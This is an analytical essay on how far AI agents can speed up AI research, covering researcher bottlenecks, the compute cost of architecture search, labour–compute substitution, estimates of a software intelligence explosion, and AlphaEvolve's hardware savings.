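In December 2025, Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster of Meta proposed "co-improvement", in which developers train AI specifically to do research with people (*AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*). People and AI would share every stage, including choosing problems, building benchmarks, proposing methods, running experiments and analysing errors. Foerster helped build the AI Scientist, but he and Weston think that removing people from research is the wrong goal. They contrast co-improvement with self-improving AI, in which they include neural architecture search.

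They argue that research collaboration between people and AI would be faster and safer than having AI improve itself alone. The great advances in AI usually joined a new method to new data, as when AlexNet, an early deep image network, was trained on ImageNet. People found these combinations only after many dead ends, so anything that makes people better at research should bring the next one sooner. People and AI currently have different strengths, and AI cannot yet improve itself alone. Developers made models good at coding by training them for it, so they could also train models to collaborate on research. People who take part at each step can also steer the work, whereas a system left alone might pursue a badly specified goal.

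Some of the cases support them. Karpathy's agent and the May speedrun agents both made more progress with ideas from people than they had made alone.

But these cases show only that people are useful now. Weston and Foerster expect AI to outpace people in more and more respects, and they expect successful co-improvement to end in a system that can improve itself. They also want people to remain a necessary part of all decisions. Once people no longer add anything to the research, the reasons to keep them involved would be safety or democracy, and doing so would probably slow the research. A competitor could then get ahead by leaving them out. Co-improvement could no longer be defended as the faster approach, though it might still be defended as the safer one.

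Weston and Foerster give no figure for the number of researchers. Their view suggests that demand for researchers would hold steady or even grow, because each researcher's ideas would achieve more.

### Researchers as a bottleneck

People may also become the slowest part of the process. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort and to limit progress. Kapoor and Narayanan make the same argument with Amdahl's law.

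Suppose each researcher spends four hours of a forty-hour week checking results. If agents produce five times as many results and each takes as long to check as before, checking takes half the week. At ten times as many, checking takes the whole week, and more agents add nothing unless the laboratory hires more people who can check results. On this view, laboratories will therefore need more researchers with good judgment and fewer people who mainly write code.

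OpenAI's mathematical work is an example of this burden. On 6 October 2026, the company released a large set of results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Mathematics is a favourable case because a program can check a proof written in a formal language, whereas no such program can confirm that an experiment supports the conclusion an agent draws from it.

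Scientists outside the AI companies also spend time checking AI output. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on its answers to about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the task needed more expertise. When developing a specific research question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. But when exploring possible directions, they often asked it to propose what to investigate.

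The strongest reply to the bottleneck view is that programs can do much of the checking. Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts of its agents' work each week, and only about 50 reach a person, according to IT之家. The system looks for dangerous behaviour, not bad science, but it shows that a company that trusts its filters can cut human review to one flagged transcript in 2,000. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot examine that finding properly because Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the public version, as Mowshowitz notes.

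### What this means for hiring

There is little direct evidence on hiring. The closest is a survey of 101 people for OpenAI's November report, in which the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40 percent of their team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to frontier agents.

If a team's output is proportional to its size, agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7 (10/6), because six people with agents do the work of about ten without. If larger teams are less efficient and output grows only with the square root of headcount, the factor is about 1.3. Both figures are based on opinions about how much agents help, and OpenAI's staff may overrate their own product.

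A large increase in researchers' productivity would not necessarily lead to job cuts. A laboratory whose researchers become twice as productive can halve its staff, or keep everyone and try to progress twice as fast. Competition favours keeping them, and so does the trend Bloom and colleagues found, that each further advance takes more research effort. Cuts become more likely when money spent on agents and computing power would buy more progress than the same money spent on another researcher.

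## How much hardware automated search needs

A laboratory choosing between another researcher and more GPUs needs to know how much a search costs. The fifth premise was that the hardware is cheaper than the researchers it replaces. That depends on how small the trial runs can be and on whether extra compute and extra thinking can substitute for each other at all.

### The cost of a search

A search has to pay for its trial runs and then for checking the winners at larger sizes:

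total compute = candidates × cost of a proxy run + finalists × cost of a larger run

Suppose a laboratory plans to train a language model with 10²⁵ operations and first wants a better layer design. It tests 10,000 candidates, each with a hundred-thousandth of that compute, then narrows them down in two steps.

| Stage | Runs | Operations per run | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy runs | 10,000 | 10²⁰ | 1 × 10²⁴ |
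| Medium runs | 100 | 10²² | 1 × 10²⁴ |
| Large runs | 2 | 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁴ |

The search uses 4 × 10²⁴ operations, 40 percent as many as the planned training run. Confirmation accounts for three quarters of that. A GPU doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 2.8 million hours to run the search. At $2 an hour, that costs $5.6 million, enough to pay for five or six researchers for a year at $1 million each. Training every candidate at full size would take 10,000 times as much computation as the planned run.

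If the winning design cuts the compute needed for a given quality by a tenth, the savings make up for the compute used in the search after four training runs of the planned size, or after one run if the design halves the compute. The same search saves more for a company that trains larger models, so the largest companies have the most reason to run one.

Small searches are cheap. At $2 per GPU-hour, a night of autoresearch on one GPU costs about $16, plus the language model's fee. With agents, that fee can exceed the GPU cost. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, which would rent 1,200 GPU-hours.

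At the frontier, salaries are too small a part of the budget to pay for much extra hardware. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If all the rest were hardware, a company that dismissed every researcher could buy only 50% more hardware, while Dean's formula requires a hundred times as much. So at this scale the fifth premise can hold only if a program gets more out of each GPU-hour than people do, or if better models earn the money for more GPUs.

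### Dean's forecast for chips

Dean expected automated search to add to a shortage of computing power, and listed AutoML, with its multiplier of 5 to 1,000, among the reasons deep learning was creating "insatiable" demand for compute just as ordinary processors had almost stopped improving. Processor speed had doubled every year and a half until 2003, but by 2019 Dean cited a forecast of one doubling every 20 years. Over the same period, the compute behind a selection of important AI results had doubled every 3.43 months, or grown about 11-fold a year.

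Google responded by building the TPU, a chip designed for neural networks. These networks can run on low-precision arithmetic and mostly repeat a few operations, such as multiplying grids of numbers, so the chip can omit much of the circuitry that a general-purpose processor needs. The first TPU ran trained networks 15 to 30 times faster than the GPUs and ordinary processors of its day. But a new chip takes 18 to 24 months to design, manufacture and install, and must then stay useful for at least three years. If demand really doubled every 3.43 months, it would grow 128-fold in the two years before the chip went into service.

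Dean was right that experiments would need far more compute than final training runs. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research compute in 2024 on the final training of its released models. The other 90 percent went to experiments and to training runs that did not feed directly into a product. The total was ten times the compute of the final runs, which is within Dean's range. However, people probably chose most of those experiments themselves.

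Automated search may also cost less than the example above suggests. A company already spends heavily on experiments that people choose, so a program that chooses better ones may need no additional hardware.

### How much energy the Evolved Transformer used

The best-known estimate of a search's carbon emissions was far too high. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, estimated that the search for the Evolved Transformer would emit 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about five times the lifetime emissions of an average American car, including its fuel.

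They started from the correct number of training steps, equivalent to about 3,263 full runs. They then assumed that each run would take 84 hours on eight P100 GPUs, as the large version of the original transformer does. That comes to 274,000 hours on an eight-GPU machine. After adding the electricity that an average data centre uses for cooling and other overheads, they estimated a total of 656 megawatt-hours.

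*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) puts the real figures at 7.5 megawatt-hours and 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower than Strubell's team had estimated. The biggest error was that Strubell's team overestimated the computation by a factor of about 19, because they didn't account for Google's use of a small proxy model in the search. Google's TPUs and data centres were also about five times as efficient as the hardware Strubell's team had assumed. Patterson's team included Dean and three of the people who ran the search, so it had an interest in a low figure, but it also had records that outsiders lacked.

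Some later papers compounded the error by quoting the 284 tonnes as the emissions from training a single language model. The search actually emitted about 1,300 times as much as one training run of the small network it found. If the new design cut the energy used in each run by a tenth, people would have to train that network 13,000 times to save as much energy as the search used. A single training run 13,000 times as large would save the same amount, provided the design still cut energy use by a tenth at that size.

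### Designs that only pay off at scale

The Evolved Transformer search and the example above both needed little compute because each used a small proxy. That saving is wasted if the proxy leads the search to the wrong designs, which can happen even when every measurement is exact.

Suppose the part of an existing design's loss that training can remove falls with compute *c* as c^(−0.050), while a new design's falls as c^(−0.055). In the proxy runs, this part of the loss is 2 percent higher for the new design, which therefore seems to need about 1.5 times as much compute to match the existing one. A search program that keeps whatever has the lowest loss in the proxy runs would discard the new design. But the new design catches up when both have 52 times the proxy's compute. At 100,000 times the proxy's compute, its loss is about 4 percent lower, and the existing design would need more than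 twice as much compute to match it.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, argue that the most important advances in language modelling behaved like this. An earlier study had estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To find out which methods were responsible, Gundlach and colleagues removed them from a small transformer one at a time. Most changes, such as a better activation function or kind of normalisation, saved less than half the compute, and together all the changes they tested reduced it by a factor of less than 10.

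They then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The gap widened because the transformer's loss fell more steeply as compute increased. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, they estimate that the move from LSTMs to early transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352.

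The other big gain came from correcting a rule for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more text. The rule, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, gave too little to text. DeepMind's later "Chinchilla" rule increases both in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction produced a 3.7-fold gain by 2023. They put the total improvement they can explain at about 3,360-fold, and these two changes account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale.

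Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate very far from a largest transformer of 29 million parameters, and a small error in the slope becomes a large one when compute grows a hundred thousand times or more. When they made the gap between the slopes 25 percent larger or smaller, the two algorithmic changes still accounted for most of the gain. But researchers have studied how to scale transformers much more than how to scale LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might have done better.

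If they are right, the third premise fails for the discoveries that matter most. A laboratory short of compute could not benefit from such a discovery and might not even notice it. The vision transformer is another example, since it performed worse than convolutional networks until it had enough data.

### Small runs that predict large ones

Gundlach and colleagues also replaced the activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule of a modern transformer with those of an early one. As compute grew, the two versions improved at almost the same rate. This is good evidence that a search over such components can use small models and that the saving should hold at larger sizes, as it did across the sizes tested in the Primer experiments.

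Combining the results of separate searches can overstate the total gain. In their experiments, multiplying the gains from individual changes gave a factor of 21.7, but a network with all the changes improved by a factor of only 7.9.

For a design that people have already chosen, small runs can predict a large one very well. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It fitted a curve of the form

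loss = a · c^(−k) + floor

where the floor is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, also uses loss this way. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool and gives forecasting a model's strength after pretraining as an example. (Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text.) It does not cover the reinforcement learning that follows, so a search scored by pretraining loss cannot improve that stage.

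Training settings can transfer too, if engineers set up the network for it. Greg Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, worked out how to adjust each layer's starting weights and learning rate so that the best settings stay roughly the same as a network gets wider. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings in one with 6.7 billion, which beat the published results of a GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took 7 percent as much compute as the large model's pretraining.

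A search can look for designs that scale well in the same way, by training each candidate at several sizes and comparing slopes. Adding runs of 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ operations to one of 10²⁰ increases the computation by only 11 percent. In the earlier example, the new design's loss would be 4.4 percent higher than the old one's in the smallest runs but only 2 percent higher in the largest, and this narrowing gap would be a reason to keep the new design in the search.

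Such a trend can also be wrong. Kaplan's 2020 rule was fitted to small runs, and Gundlach and colleagues say it failed because the models were too small, the parameter count left out the part that represents tokens, and the warm-up period at the start of training stayed the same length at every model size. Small runs are therefore most dependable for improving a design that people already know how to scale, which is what most searches since 2016 have done.

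The savings from architecture search are also limited because it does not improve the training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training recipes and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data cut the compute needed for a given benchmark score 12-fold, while better models and training methods cut it 3.7-fold. Programs can search for better data too, but loss on a fixed text is a poor score for comparing models trained on different text. Patel and Han had to use benchmarks instead, which gave noisier results, so a data search would probably need more runs per candidate.

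### Can more thinking replace more chips?

Suppose agents multiply a laboratory's research labour by a hundred while its hardware stays the same. How much faster research goes depends on how well labour can replace compute. Economists describe this with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. With equal weights on labour *L* and compute *K*, research output is

Y = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

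The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can stand in for the other. At σ = 1 the formula becomes Y = √(L × K). If both start at 1, so does output, and these are the results of raising them:

| Elasticity σ | 100 × labour | 10,000 × labour | 100 × labour and 2 × compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | 33 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.9 |

At an elasticity of 2, a researcher who thinks carefully enough can do without most experiments. At 0.5, output can never exceed twice its starting level without more hardware, however many agents the laboratory runs, because they all wait for the same GPUs. Once output is near that ceiling, doubling the hardware almost doubles it. Any elasticity below 1 implies a ceiling, but at 0.9 it is 512 times the starting level and would not matter for a long time.

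Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A company that spends its money efficiently uses more compute per researcher when researchers become more expensive relative to compute:

log(K/L) = constant + σ × log(wage / price of compute)

If that price ratio rises by 10 percent, the elasticity is about 2 when compute per researcher rises by 20 percent and about 0.5 when it rises by 5 percent.

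Whitfill and Wu did the calculation in two ways and got opposite answers. When they measured compute in operations, the elasticity was about 2.6, so labour could easily replace compute. They then measured compute by how many experiments it could run at the size of a leading model. Leading models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive even as operations became cheaper. With this measure, the elasticity was close to zero, which would make experiments almost irreplaceable. The data were rough and covered few companies, and Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

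Which estimate is closer to the truth depends on the third premise, that is, on whether researchers need experiments at the scale of leading models. The first is closer if small runs predict the results of large ones, because a laboratory can then run many experiments on the hardware it has, and the second is closer if only large runs can show whether an idea is good.

### What Anthropic's acceleration implies

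METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace doubled gives another way to judge the elasticity. Lorica reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the doubling. Cotra works out how much more research labour such a doubling would take in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

Capability depends on both methods and training compute, so if compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve at more than twice their old rate to double overall progress. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study, puts the required speedup in methods at two to three times. At an elasticity of 1 with equal weights, labour has to rise by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones are used up, so Cotra guesses that labour would currently have to rise about tenfold. Anthropic's staff,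 asked informally, said about twelvefold.

With an elasticity of 0.5 and the same weights, no amount of labour could more than double the pace, so methods could not improve at three times the old rate. This is weak evidence against a very low elasticity, because the equal weights are only an assumption and staff may overestimate how much agents help them. According to Lorica, METR's estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks. An acceleration of 1.4 would need only 2.3 times the labour even at an elasticity of 0.5. Outsiders can't narrow the range without the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report.

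### Could software improve itself on fixed hardware?

The most ambitious version of the argument requires no new chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers what would happen once AI could do all AI research. More efficient software would let the same chips run more AI systems doing research, and these would improve the software further.

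Whether this loop speeds up or dies away depends on a number called *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Suppose each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, and they do twice as much research. The time each doubling takes then changes by a factor of

2^(1/r − 1)

The loop speeds up only if r is greater than 1. If the first doubling takes six months and r is 2, the factor is 0.71 and the next two doublings take 4.2 and 3 months. If r is 0.5, the factor is 2 and they take 12 and 24 months.

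Forethought estimated r by comparing software progress with the growth in the number of human researchers. The compute needed to train a language model to a given level had halved about every eight months, and the cost of running one had halved about every 3.6 months. The report used six months for both. The loop would accelerate if research effort had taken longer than six months to double, and Forethought concluded that it probably had. If so, fully automated research could produce much better AI within months on the same hardware.

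But this estimate credits all the progress to people, when researchers also had more and more compute in those years. The figures that Cunningham and colleagues collect make it possible to count both. Staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. With equal weights on staff and chips and an elasticity of 1, research input grew about 2.9-fold a year. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from about threefold a year for pretraining alone to tenfold for the whole process, which puts r between about 1.0 and 2.2.

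On fixed hardware, doubling the labour then multiplies research input by only √2, or half a doubling, so r has to exceed 2 rather than 1. Only the highest estimates of algorithmic progress would put r above 2, and only slightly.

Forethought replies that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. If efficiency doubles and every experiment needs half the compute, the effective supply of compute doubles along with the labour, and the bar falls back to 1. The same applies to training runs, which Forethought names as the other main obstacle because each new generation can take months to train. This reply works if researchers can shrink their experiments as methods improve, but not if they always need experiments as large as the hardware allows, as Whitfill and Wu assume in their second calculation.

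Another difficulty, from Gundlach's results, is that some past gains appeared only because training budgets kept growing, and would have been smaller on fixed hardware. Tom Davidson, a co-author of the Forethought report, accepts this but thinks the effect is small. His *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives an invented example in which a company trains one model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the second model, so the apparent gain is 3.3-fold. If the company uses the 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ operations, the gain is 2.5-fold. The example covers a threefold increase in one year, whereas Gundlach's comparison covers a decade of growth.

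Even in Davidson's example, the correction lowers the growth rate of efficiency, and so r, by about a quarter. That would hardly matter if r were 3, but it would lower the highest value above from 2.2 to below 2. Davidson made up the example's numbers for illustration and asks companies to publish the real ones.

Cunningham and colleagues use current data to estimate the strength of the feedback loop between AI capability and AI research. They measure capability on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a gain of about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared, which is about 60 percent of what the loop needs. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation rough and see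 signs that the figure is rising.

They also point out that hardware will not stay fixed. AI companies already earn more money from better models and use it to buy more chips. Assuming fixed hardware is useful for testing how much software can do alone, but a company that wants faster progress has no reason to stop buying chips.

### Searches that save hardware

A search can also make up for the computing it uses by getting more work out of existing hardware. When a network is too big for one chip, engineers have to decide which chip runs each part. In an early example from Dean's 2018 slides, a Google program learned to do this by reinforcement learning, rewarded for reducing the measured time per training step. Its placements ran about 19 percent faster than an expert's for a translation network, and a later version's ran 54 percent faster.

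Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve applied the idea much more widely. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe in *AlphaEvolve*, Gemini language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and an evolutionary procedure chooses which versions to build on. It improved three kinds of program that affect how much hardware Google needs:

- **Data-centre scheduling.** A machine can run out of memory while its processors still have room, and the spare capacity then goes to waste. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for assigning jobs to machines that recovers, on average, 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources worldwide. In a fleet of a million machines, that is worth 7,000.
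- **Kernels**, the programs that carry out heavy calculations on a chip. AlphaEvolve made an important kernel for training Gemini 23 percent faster on average, which shortened Gemini's training by 1 percent. It also sped up a widely used attention kernel by 32 percent.
- **Chip circuits.** It simplified an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU by removing unneeded bits, and Google's engineers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly.

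In December 2025, Google Cloud began offering AlphaEvolve to outside companies through an early-access programme.

These searches avoid most of the computation described above. AlphaEvolve can score a kernel by timing it and a scheduling rule by simulating a data centre, so candidates need no training runs. A faster kernel that gives the same answers is also an improvement at any model size. One percent of a training run of 10²⁵ operations is 10²³ operations, enough for a thousand of the proxy runs in the earlier example.

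But savings of this kind are limited. If making a kernel 23 percent faster shortens training by 1 percent, the kernel took up about 5 percent of the training time, so making it infinitely fast would save about 5 percent at most. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity and so can become at most twice as fast. They expect "growth spurts" in such areas, followed by a return to the pace of whatever AI cannot yet speed up. New training methods have no such obvious limit, but finding them requires training runs.

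### Smaller training runs, more experiments

Better methods can also reduce the compute needed for training itself, as recent Claude models show. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were the most capable models available at the time. Public estimates of their training compute have usually been too high. According to Kaplan, algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in models' capabilities in recent years.

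Kaplan nevertheless calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because the compute used to train a model doesn't include the experiments that produced its methods. If Anthropic divides its compute as OpenAI reportedly did in 2024, with nine operations for research for every one for final training, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations required another 4.5 × 10²⁶ for research. A company can therefore keep its training runs the same size and still need more chips every year for experiments.
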